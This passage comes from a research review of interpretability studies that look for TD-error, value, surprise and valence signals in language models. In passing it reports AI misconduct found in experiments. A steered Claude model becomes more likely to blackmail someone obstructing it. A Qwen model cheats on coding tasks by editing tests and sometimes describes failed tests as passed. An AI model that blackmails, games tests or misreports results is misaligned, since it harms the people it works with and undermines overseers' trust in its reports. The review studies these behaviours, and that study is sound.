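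Four latents, each in a different block from block 40 onward, had correlations of at least 0.75 with the agent's TD error. These are higher than the correlation in the two-step game, but a trend over time could explain part of them. If an agent's estimates start at zero, its first ordinary moves all have an error of −1, and the errors then shrink toward 0 as it learns. The researchers averaged the errors over all previous transitions, which makes this trend more prominent. A latent that only tracked the length of the record would therefore also correlate with the averaged error. The researchers compared the latents with errors from an agent trained on random rewards, but this would not rule out that explanation, because there is no reason to expect those errors to follow the same trend.

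Setting all four latents to 0 made Llama significantly worse at predicting the agents' moves, while zeroing the least-correlated latents in the same blocks had very little effect. Again, the latents affect the predictions, but it is unclear what they do. Repeating the test on the records with random rewards could reveal more. If zeroing the four latents does as much harm there, where the rewards contain no useful information, the latents probably help Llama to follow sequences of moves in general.

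### A graph without rewards

The third task has no rewards. Llama read a sequence of 401 words produced by a random walk on a hidden graph of 15 words. The graph has three communities of five words, with a few links between communities. Each word has four neighbors, all equally likely to come next, so the best possible accuracy at predicting the next word is 25%. Llama reached this accuracy after about 100 steps.

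TD learning can be useful even here. Instead of the value of a state, a learner can estimate how often it will visit each state in the future. The successor representation M(s, j) is the expected number of visits to word j when the walk starts from word s, with later visits counting for less. For a step from s to s′, the error for word j is

δⱼ = 1[s = j] + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)

The first term is 1 if s is j and 0 otherwise. Suppose the walk moves from "cake" to "gift", M(cake, horse) is 2, M(gift, horse) is 3 and γ is 0.99. The error for "horse" is 0 + 2.97 − 2 = 0.97. It is positive because "horse" should now come up more often, regardless of whether that would be good or bad.

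Demircan and colleagues compared this account with a simpler one, in which Llama counts how often each word follows each other word. For every word, they found the latent that best matched each learner's estimates and errors, then averaged the correlations:

| Quantity | TD learner | Counting learner |
|---|---|---|
| What it has learned | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Its error signal | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The counting learner's error signal is surprise, based on the probabilities it has learned so far. A second method, which compares whole sets of activations instead of single latents, also favored the TD learner.

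The gap between 0.60 and 0.18 is evidence that the latents do not simply track surprise. But the task is poorly suited to finding a surprise signal. Once a learner knows the graph, every step has a surprisal of 2 bits, because each of the four neighbors has a probability of 1/4. A graph with some common and some rare transitions would be a fairer test. Researchers could also measure surprisal from Llama's output probabilities, without a counting model.

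Lesioning the latent that correlated best with the TD error, in block 64, lowered Llama's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Guessing among the 15 words would give 6.7%, so Llama lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing. The lesion also made the next block's activations reflect the three communities less clearly, and later latents correlated less with the successor representation.

A loss this large is somewhat surprising for an error signal that concerns one word. Each word is the correct answer on about one step in 15, so removing its error should mainly affect a small share of the predictions. The latent may contribute to predictions about many words, or zeroing it may have caused general damage.

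The correlation with the TD error recovered within a few blocks, but the accuracy did not. Later blocks may have recomputed the error from its parts or received a copy by another route. If those blocks needed only the error, its absence there can't explain the lower accuracy, because it was available again. The blocks just after the lesion might have used the error before it recovered, or the latent might affect predictions for some other reason. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by restoring the error a block or two after the lesion and checking whether accuracy recovers. Until that is done, this result also stays at the second grade.

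The analyses of the three tasks used different SAEs and identified different latents, so they do not show that Llama has one general TD signal. Demircan and colleagues suggest repeating the work with SAEs that cover many tasks, and with other language models. No replication in another model seems to have appeared yet.

### "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons"

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) looked for similar signals in language models as they solve problems, mostly in mathematics. Here the state is the problem plus the text written so far. The reward is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, so a state's value is roughly the model's chance of success.

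Xu and colleagues estimate this value with a probe that reads the residual stream at one layer. The probe has a hidden layer of 1,024 units, so it can compute things that a linear probe can't. They train it by TD learning, adjusting its estimates to reduce the errors between successive states, and leave the language model unchanged.

Xu and colleagues prune the probe's inputs to find out which parts of the residual stream it depends on. For each number in the stream, they add up the absolute values of the weights that connect it to the probe's hidden layer, then remove the numbers with the smallest totals. Even with 99% of its inputs removed, the probe can still predict from the problem alone whether the model will succeed. They call the most important remaining inputs "value neurons", although these are coordinates of the residual stream and not separate units.

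The probe may partly measure how hard a problem looks. Xu and colleagues fitted it on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and applied it to the easier problems in GSM8K. Given one problem that the model would solve and one that it would fail, the probe ranked the first higher 69% of the time. Ranking by problem length alone gave the correct order 66% of the time.

The "dopamine neurons" are coordinates that predict changes in the value probe's estimate. Before the final answer, the error is δ = γV(s′) − V(s), where γ is 0.99999. If the estimated chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.8 when the model finds a key step, the error is almost exactly 0.5. At the final answer, it is the reward minus the last estimate. But the model gets no feedback on whether its answer was correct, so it can represent this final error only as far as it can estimate whether the answer is correct.

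In the first version of the paper, the evidence for dopamine neurons consisted of examples. The value of one coordinate in layer 5 of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose when the model reached a key conclusion and dropped when it made a mistake. Xu and colleagues had selected 50 coordinates per layer because they showed this kind of pattern, so the examples illustrate the idea more than they test it.

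The current version adds a second probe, with 32 hidden units, that predicts δ from activations averaged over each paragraph of the solution. Xu and colleagues keep only paragraphs where |δ| is above 0.3, meaning the estimated chance of success changed by more than 30 percentage points. With this threshold, the rank correlation between predicted and actual errors averaged 0.28 across the layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. It was 0.15 with a threshold of 0.1 and 0.19 with 0.4.

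These correlations are weak, although individual layers may do better than the average. They are also hard to interpret because the threshold removes small errors, so a probe that only distinguishes large improvements from large setbacks could do fairly well without tracking the size of the error. The researchers also rescale each coordinate by its average and spread over the whole solution, so the probe's input for an early paragraph contains some information about later text that is not available to the model at that point.

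### Zeroing the value neurons

Xu and colleagues did find a large causal effect, but of the value neurons. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved 75.2% of the MATH500 problems, they zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in one layer at a time. As a control, they zeroed a random 1% of coordinates in the same layer:

| Layer | Accuracy without value neurons | Accuracy without random coordinates |
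|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% |

Factual recall changed little, so the lesion did not simply destroy the model's ability to produce language. But recalling a fact takes a few tokens, while solving a competition problem can take a thousand or more. If the lesion added a 0.1% chance at each token of a mistake that ruins the answer, a five-token answer would avoid such a mistake 99.5% of the time, but a 1,000-token solution only 37%. General damage could therefore ruin the mathematics and barely affect recall. A better control would be a long task that doesn't require estimating the chance of success, such as copying a long list in reverse.

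Another possible explanation is that the value neurons have unusually large activations. A few coordinates in a language model can have far larger activations than the rest, and zeroing one may badly damage the model's performance whatever it encodes. Fitting a probe may favor such coordinates, since a small change to their weights has a large effect on the probe's output. A random control would usually miss them. If five coordinates in a layer were critical, a random 1% of the layer's coordinates would include none of them about 95% of the time.

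Xu and colleagues tested this explanation in layer 2 by removing four other things known for their outsized influence: massive activations (a few extremely large values), super weights (individual weights with a large effect on the output), rogue dimensions (coordinates that dominate comparisons between activations) and attention sinks (tokens that attract much of the attention). ARC, in the last column, is a set of science questions.

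| Removed in layer 2 | MATH500 | GSM8K | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.2% | 93.0% | 82.2% |
| Massive activations | 76.0% | 91.6% | 83.0% |
| Super weights | 74.6% | 91.2% | 80.4% |
| Rogue dimensions | 65.8% | 81.6% | 79.8% |
| Attention sinks | 73.2% | 93.0% | 81.6% |
| Value neurons | 37.0% | 52.8% | 66.2% |

None of these removals did nearly as much harm as removing the value neurons, which makes the large-activation explanation less likely for layer 2. But the largest drop in accuracy was in layer 5, which these controls don't cover. Also, none of the controls removed coordinates matched to the value neurons in both number and activation size.

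In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable*, Fujisawa and Kondo compared a Qwen model with a version fine-tuned on mathematics by reinforcement learning. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that finds components in two models at once. Some components specific to one model reappeared when they retrained the crosscoder from a different random start. But in a test with 100 pairs, removing these components had no detectable task-specific effect beyond that of a random control of matched magnitude. The test could have missed a modest effect, and these components are not value neurons. Still, the result shows that a component can be reproducible without having a demonstrable role in the task.

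Xu and colleagues also rely partly on reproducibility. They found many of the same value neurons across different datasets, and in both a base model and versions fine-tuned from it. Coordinates with unusually large activations might also stay in the same places, so this overlap doesn't distinguish the two explanations. They describe their interventions as preliminary, and list large activations and the stability of the probe when the model generates new solutions as unresolved confounds. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, pre-registered replication that improved their understanding of the results.

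The value-neuron lesion therefore reaches the second grade, some effect, but for value, not error. Even a specific effect would show only that the model uses an estimate of its chance of success. For instance, it might use that estimate to adjust how carefully it works, without comparing the estimate with anything.

Xu and colleagues zeroed the top 20% of value neurons in earlier layers of the 14-billion-parameter model and measured the effect on the dopamine neuron in layer 5. Its peaks and troughs moved, whereas zeroing a random 20% of coordinates left its overall pattern intact. This suggests that the dopamine neuron depends on the value neurons or on something else that the lesion damaged. Removing 20% of value neurons could have changed almost any signal downstream, since removing 1% was enough to severely impair the smaller model. Xu and colleagues do not report lesioning the dopamine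 neurons, so the experiment doesn't test whether anything depends on them. The dopamine neurons can't yet receive any of the four grades, not even "no effect", because nobody has reported changing them and measuring what the model does.

### Search guided by the dopamine probe

The dopamine probe does have a practical use. Xu and colleagues used its output to score reasoning steps and guide a search for better solutions. The search reached 72.3% accuracy, compared with 67.3% for the best alternative method. A probe fitted on MATH500 also helped on GSM8K, where the search reached 94.4%. The best alternative, a separate model that scores reasoning steps, reached 92.8%, and the language model's ordinary output reached 90.7%.

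Here the search program uses the scores to decide which of the model's proposed steps to keep. The model receives only the text that the program has kept, not the scores. The higher accuracy therefore shows that the activations contain useful information about the quality of a step, but not that the model uses this information when it runs without the search program.

A probe for value alone could guide the search equally well, whether the program compares single steps or complete solutions. Suppose the estimated chance of success is 0.6, and two candidate steps would change it to 0.7 and 0.5. With γ close to 1, their errors are 0.1 and −0.1, so the program picks the first step. It would make the same choice by comparing 0.7 and 0.5 directly, because both candidates start from the same state and the program subtracts the same 0.6 from each. When the program adds up the errors over a complete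 solution, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the last value minus the first. Every solution to the same problem starts from the same first value, so ranking solutions by their summed errors gives the same order as ranking them by their last values.

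## Surprise, mismatch and signs of failure in language models

A language model could represent errors other than the TD error. Its activations could indicate that the last token was unlikely, that an answer doesn't match what the model was about to write, or that a task is going badly. Researchers have recently found activations that track all three, and have changed many of them to test their effects.

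### Surprise at the last token

The search for TD errors in Llama estimated surprise with a counting model. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, instead measured it from the probabilities that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave to each token. They grouped activations at layer 21 by the surprisal of the token the model had just read, then averaged each group. The averages lay along a curve in order of surprisal. This shows that activations change with surprise, but not how accurately a probe could recover the surprisal of a single token.

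They suspected that surprise affects the model's confidence in its next prediction. They measured the uncertainty of that prediction by its entropy, H, which is the surprisal that the model should expect on average. G. and Lindsey kept a text fixed, added one more token, which could be likely or unlikely, and measured how the entropy changed. If S is the surprisal of the added token, the change roughly followed

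ΔH / H ≈ a(S − H) / H + β

The difference S − H is positive if the token was more surprising than expected and negative if it was less surprising. Like the TD error of an agent with accurate values, it averages to zero when the model draws tokens from its own probabilities. Suppose H is 2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), a is 0.2 and β is 0. A token with a surprisal of 3 nats raises the entropy to 2.2 nats, and one with a surprisal of 1 nat lowers it to 1.8. In chats, β was strongly negative, so the model became more confident even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

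An unlikely word's meaning may also make the text after it harder to predict. G. and Lindsey therefore kept the text the same and steered layers 0 to 39 toward the average activations for a chosen level of surprise. The entropy of the next prediction rose when they steered toward high surprise and fell when they steered toward low surprise. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain these opposite effects, but rarity might, because the high-surprise averages probably include more rare words. Steering toward the average activations for rare words that the model had expected would test this.

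The model's activations also varied in an orderly way with the entropy of the prediction it was about to make, but steering them had almost no effect. Pushing the activations toward the averages for entropies between 0 and 0.93 nats moved the actual entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 in web text. G. and Lindsey conclude that the model's confidence does not substantially depend on this representation, although it is easy to decode. The comparison with the surprise experiment isn't quite even, because they steered only layers 4 to 20 this time, which left more layers to recalculate the entropy afterwards.

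A probe for surprise fitted to web text might also miss the signal in a conversation that the model itself had written. When the model read its own replies, the directions for surprise and entropy were nearly perpendicular to the directions when it read another model's replies in the same chat format.

Becoming less confident is a sensible response to surprise, but it doesn't correct anything. The steering experiment measured only the uncertainty of the next prediction. To test whether the model uses the surprise signal to correct its predictions, researchers could give it a story about someone who puts salt in tea. They would raise the signal at the first "salt", stop steering, and check whether the model gives "salt" a higher probability when the person makes tea again.

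### Words the model did not choose

Prefilling means writing the first words of a model's answer and letting the model continue from there. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) used prefilling to test whether a model compares its answer with its earlier activations. When Lindsey prefilled an unrelated word and asked about it, the model replied that it had not meant to write the word. When Lindsey also added the matching concept to the activations at earlier tokens, the model accepted the word as intended. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the reply must have depended on the earlier activations.

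Some models can also detect a change to their activations without being able to identify it. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated another of Lindsey's tests, in which the researcher adds a concept to a model's activations and asks whether it notices anything. Large open-source models could tell that something was unusual even when they could not reliably name the concept, and their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete things. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports no false alarms across a range of prompts and traces the detection to many directions in the MLP layers. A signal that only indicates an anomaly could make a model more cautious but could not indicate which prediction to correct.

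G. and Lindsey looked for the comparison behind such reports. They gave Llama an open prompt, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and began its answer with "Haggis is". After answering, the model judged whether someone had prefilled the opening. For the five topics where short prefills reliably triggered detection, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

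The researchers then changed what the model could retrieve from the prompt. A transformer stores keys and values for each earlier token in a cache, and attention at later tokens reads from this cache. They replaced the entries for the open prompt with those from a prompt that asked the model to describe haggis. The visible text stayed the same, but the probability of "prefilled" dropped below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. When the model had freely chosen another food, the entries from the haggis prompt could instead lead it to report a prefill that had never happened. This worked for all eight topics they tried, but only at some of the points where they made the replacement.

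The replacement worked even when the model had finished its answer and was about to judge it. The verdict therefore can't depend only on an error signal that the model stored when it read "Haggis is". The model seems to keep the prompt and the answer available and compare them when it has to give a verdict. A researcher with access to the cache could have calculated the mismatch before the model needed to.

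The comparison is also separate from the surprise signal. G. and Lindsey split the effect of the replacement into a part along the directions for surprise and entropy and a part perpendicular to them. The first part alone did not change the verdict, while the second reproduced the full effect.

The researchers interpret the cached entries as the model's intended topic. But the second prompt names haggis, so the model may only be checking whether the answer fits the question. A better control would swap entries between two open prompts, such as "Think of a food" and "Name a food", when the model chooses a different food for each. Either way, these experiments show that a mismatch affects the model's report, but not that the model learns from it.

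### Rewarded and punished runs in a maze

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, looked for signs of success and failure in language models by training them on a task with almost no emotional content. One, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, learned by reinforcement learning to move through a maze of emoji. It answered N, E, S or W to text prompts that described the neighboring squares. A ruler brought a reward, a card index a penalty, and a receipt a very small penalty.

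Han and colleagues then averaged the model's activations for moves onto each emoji. They made a punishment vector by subtracting the average for all other moves from the average for moves onto the penalized emoji, and made a reward vector the same way. The two pointed in almost opposite directions. This is partly due to the subtraction, because the average subtracted to make each vector includes the moves used to make the other. If the averages for the three emoji formed an equilateral triangle, the cosine between the two vectors would already be −0.5. In a discussion of *How's it going?*, Han reports that the vectors remain nearly opposite when both are made by subtracting only the neutral emoji's average. An equilateral triangle would then give a cosine of +0.5, so this result is much better evidence for a single axis from bad to good.

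The axis also tracked success outside the maze. The reward vector was more active on correct answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and the punishment vector on incorrect ones, even among answers the model gave with similar confidence. However, Williams notes that for the mathematics problems, the researchers told the model "That's right" or "That's wrong" and measured the axis just afterwards. The axis may therefore have tracked the feedback rather than a mistake the model had found itself.

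Steering with the punishment vector made the model backtrack more, sometimes in endless loops of self-correction. It also made the model refuse more requests, describe its own state more negatively, and give a lower probability to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. The reward vector had the opposite effects. Both vectors had the same effects in models that Han and colleagues had not trained on the maze, including models with no training beyond text prediction. Maze training therefore seems to have connected the maze's outcomes to an axis that already existed in the model.

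Two details suggest that the axis is not an error signal. The results largely held when the researchers replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training, which uses examples of correct moves and has no reward. The prompt also shows the neighboring squares, so a trained model can predict when it is about to step on a penalized emoji. If it predicts the penalty, the TD error is close to zero, but the punishment vector is still active. A direct test would compare penalties that the model could predict with penalties that it couldn't.

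### A level or a change

A low value means that things are going badly, while a negative TD error means that they have just become worse than expected. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) found a direction that represents value in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. To find it, they wrote 300 conversations in which an assistant guesses a hidden rule for rewriting paragraphs, such as "include a dash", and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the first paragraph after the assistant had discovered the rule and subtracted the average activation before the required feature, such as the dash, from the average after it.

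This direction was useful on quite different tasks. In solutions to competition mathematics problems, values along it were lower when the model corrected itself with words like "Wait", and they fell sharply just before the correction. They were also usually higher for correct code than for the same code with bugs. Steering toward low values made the model backtrack more often, while steering toward high values made it persist.

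The sharp fall before a correction looks like a negative TD error, but the steering results suggest that the model responds to the level. Jiang and colleagues steered every token. If steering adds c to the value at each token, it changes the TD error by

γ(V′ + c) − (V + c) − (γV′ − V) = (γ − 1)c

With γ close to 1, this is almost zero. Steering still changed how often the model backtracked, so the effect probably didn't come from a comparison of successive values. It could have come from a comparison with an expectation that steering didn't change. Lowering the value at a single token and restoring it at the next would help distinguish these possibilities.

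Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, give another way to distinguish a level from an error. They had three models write short stories in which everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering data, went either well or badly. The difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story gave a direction they call task badness. They then gave the models the sentence "Your fix has now failed the test suite for the N time", along with the number of seconds the test had taken. Task badness rose with the number of failures and flattened out at about ten. Changing the number of seconds had no comparable effect.

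An error signal should do the opposite, because repeated failures become less surprising. Suppose a learner is certain at first that its fix will pass. It counts a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and corrects its estimate by a quarter of the error each time:

| Failures so far | Error at the latest failure | Estimated chance that the next test fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 25% |
| 2 | −0.75 | 44% |
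| 3 | −0.56 | 58% |
| 10 | −0.08 | 94% |

Task badness rises and then levels off, like the last column. The comparison is limited because the prompts only stated the number of failures, and the models had not gone through them one by one. Directions with similar descriptions can also be quite different. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built a value axis using Jiang and colleagues' method, it was almost perpendicular to task badness, possibly because the two were built from such different texts.

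### Steering while the model reads

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether models act on activations associated with good and bad states. For each of seven models, they subtracted the average activation on passages about states like dread and frustration from the average on passages about states like relief and contentment. The experiment then had three steps:

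1. Without steering, the model visits two places with arbitrary names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, and describes each of them six times.
2. The researchers run the same text through the model again and steer only at the passages about one zone.
3. They stop steering and ask the model which zone it wants to continue in.

The text is the same whatever the researchers do in the second step, so only the cached keys and values can carry the effect. The researchers measured the log-probability of the steered zone's name minus that of the other zone's name. This difference rose with positive steering and fell with negative steering, and larger doses changed it more. The effect was robust in five of the seven models, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

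In those five models, the effect reversed when the question was which zone to avoid, so steering had not simply made one name more likely. Random directions of equal size had much smaller effects, as did directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. Most of the models could still repeat the first passage about a zone accurately, so steering is less likely to have corrupted their memory of the text.

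The effect's timing, sign and dependence on dose fit an error signal. But the researchers supplied the signal, and as with dopamine stimulation, a reward signal could produce the same pattern. A blocking experiment would help distinguish an error signal from a reward signal because it would vary the model's prediction for a zone.

Berg and Kaiser also tested whose state the model acts on. They rewrote the passages so that a person called Maya visited the zones instead of the model. In the three models, steering Maya's visits affected the model's choice 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 times as much as steering the model's own visits. When Maya and the model both visited zones in one conversation, the model's own visits had somewhat more influence on its choice. But steering also changed its predictions about Sam, who had never been to either zone. The model seems mainly to store whether a zone is good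 or bad for whoever is choosing.

### Valence, preference, judgment or role-play

If a model backtracks more when a researcher adds Han and colleagues' punishment vector, the vector might have put the model in a state that works like displeasure, changed what it prefers, made it judge that its last step was wrong, or led it to play an assistant who has made a mistake. Williams argues that this is a general problem with the evidence for pleasant and unpleasant states in language models. The states that researchers have found are internal, are positive or negative, vary in strength, respond systematically to events and affect behavior. But preferences, judgments and representations of a character's feelings can have all these properties too.

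To distinguish them, Williams looks for typical features of pleasure and displeasure. They motivate an animal to get more or less of something, including the feeling itself, as when a person takes a painkiller. They may provide a common scale for comparing options. They belong to the one who has them, and they bias attention, memory and judgment. Han and colleagues' axis has passed few of these tests so far. Williams compares it to a chess player who keeps track of a game without feeling much about it.

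Williams applies the same argument to the emotion vectors that Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They built vectors for 171 emotions from short stories, and the main axis along which these vectors differed had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness. Steering with the "desperate" vector made the model more likely to blackmail someone who was obstructing it. However, steering with either "happy" or "sad" made blackmail less likely, so pleasantness alone didn't determine the effect. The model used the same vectors for its own character, the user and people in stories. Williams suggests the vectors may work more like beliefs about someone's emotions.

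A direction for things going badly could likewise represent a judgment about the text. The task badness direction comes from stories about other people's leaking pipes and failed soufflés. The axis in Han and colleagues' study exists in models trained only to predict text, which requires recognizing failure no matter who has failed. Berg and Kaiser's results for Maya and Sam also fit this reading, although Williams does not discuss them.

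There is some evidence on the other side. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, report a direction that responds more strongly when the pain is the speaker's own. It appears distinct from general negative emotion, but mainly because they built it by subtracting an average that included negative emotions. Measured against a neutral baseline instead, one version had a cosine of 0.77 with negative emotion. In Berg and Kaiser's study, one model could use a tool to cancel the steering, and did so on about 35% of turns under strong negative steering, compared with 7% for random directions and 4 to 5% for positive steering. This is closer to taking a painkiller, but the model's context also included the text it had written under steering, which may have prompted it to use the tool. Jiang and colleagues found that raising the value of an option where the user listed it did not make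 the model choose that option more often, which counts against reading their axis as a preference.

A judgment can still be an error signal, which is the best reply to the objection about judgment. The lever agent's z could count as a judgment that a payout was better than expected, and the agent would still use it to correct its estimate. The deciding factor is whether the system uses the signal, and further training can make it do so. Berg and Kaiser compared four training stages of the model OLMo-2-32B. The direction for good and bad states was nearly the same at every stage, but in the base model, which had only learned to predict text, steering along it hardly affected later choices. Most of the effect emerged during direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

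Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also found that changing such a direction can affect a model's actions without changing its assessment of the task. They gave a Qwen model a coding task with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by cheating, such as by editing the tests. Without steering, it cheated in 97% of runs. Subtracting a moderate amount of task badness lowered this to 39%, while steering with a random direction had no effect. The model still identified the tests as impossible to satisfy, but it kept trying legitimate fixes for longer. On a similar task, adding task badness raised the cheating rate from 41% to 87%.

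Subtracting twice as much stopped the cheating but also changed the model's judgment. In 13 of 20 runs, the model repeatedly described failed tests as passed. Even the moderate subtraction was about ten times as large as the natural rise in task badness before a cheat, so ordinary changes in the signal probably explain only part of ordinary cheating. The results also varied between models. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the direction reduced cheating on another task, but adding it did not increase cheating.

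These experiments make it likely that some models act on a representation of how well things are going, but none varied how likely a failure was while keeping the failure itself the same. A researcher could do this by telling a model that a test fails 10%, 50% or 100% of the time, then reporting a failure. A signal for failure should be equally strong in all three cases, whereas an error signal should be strongest at 10% and absent at 100%. Changing the error signal should also change the probability the model assigns to another failure.
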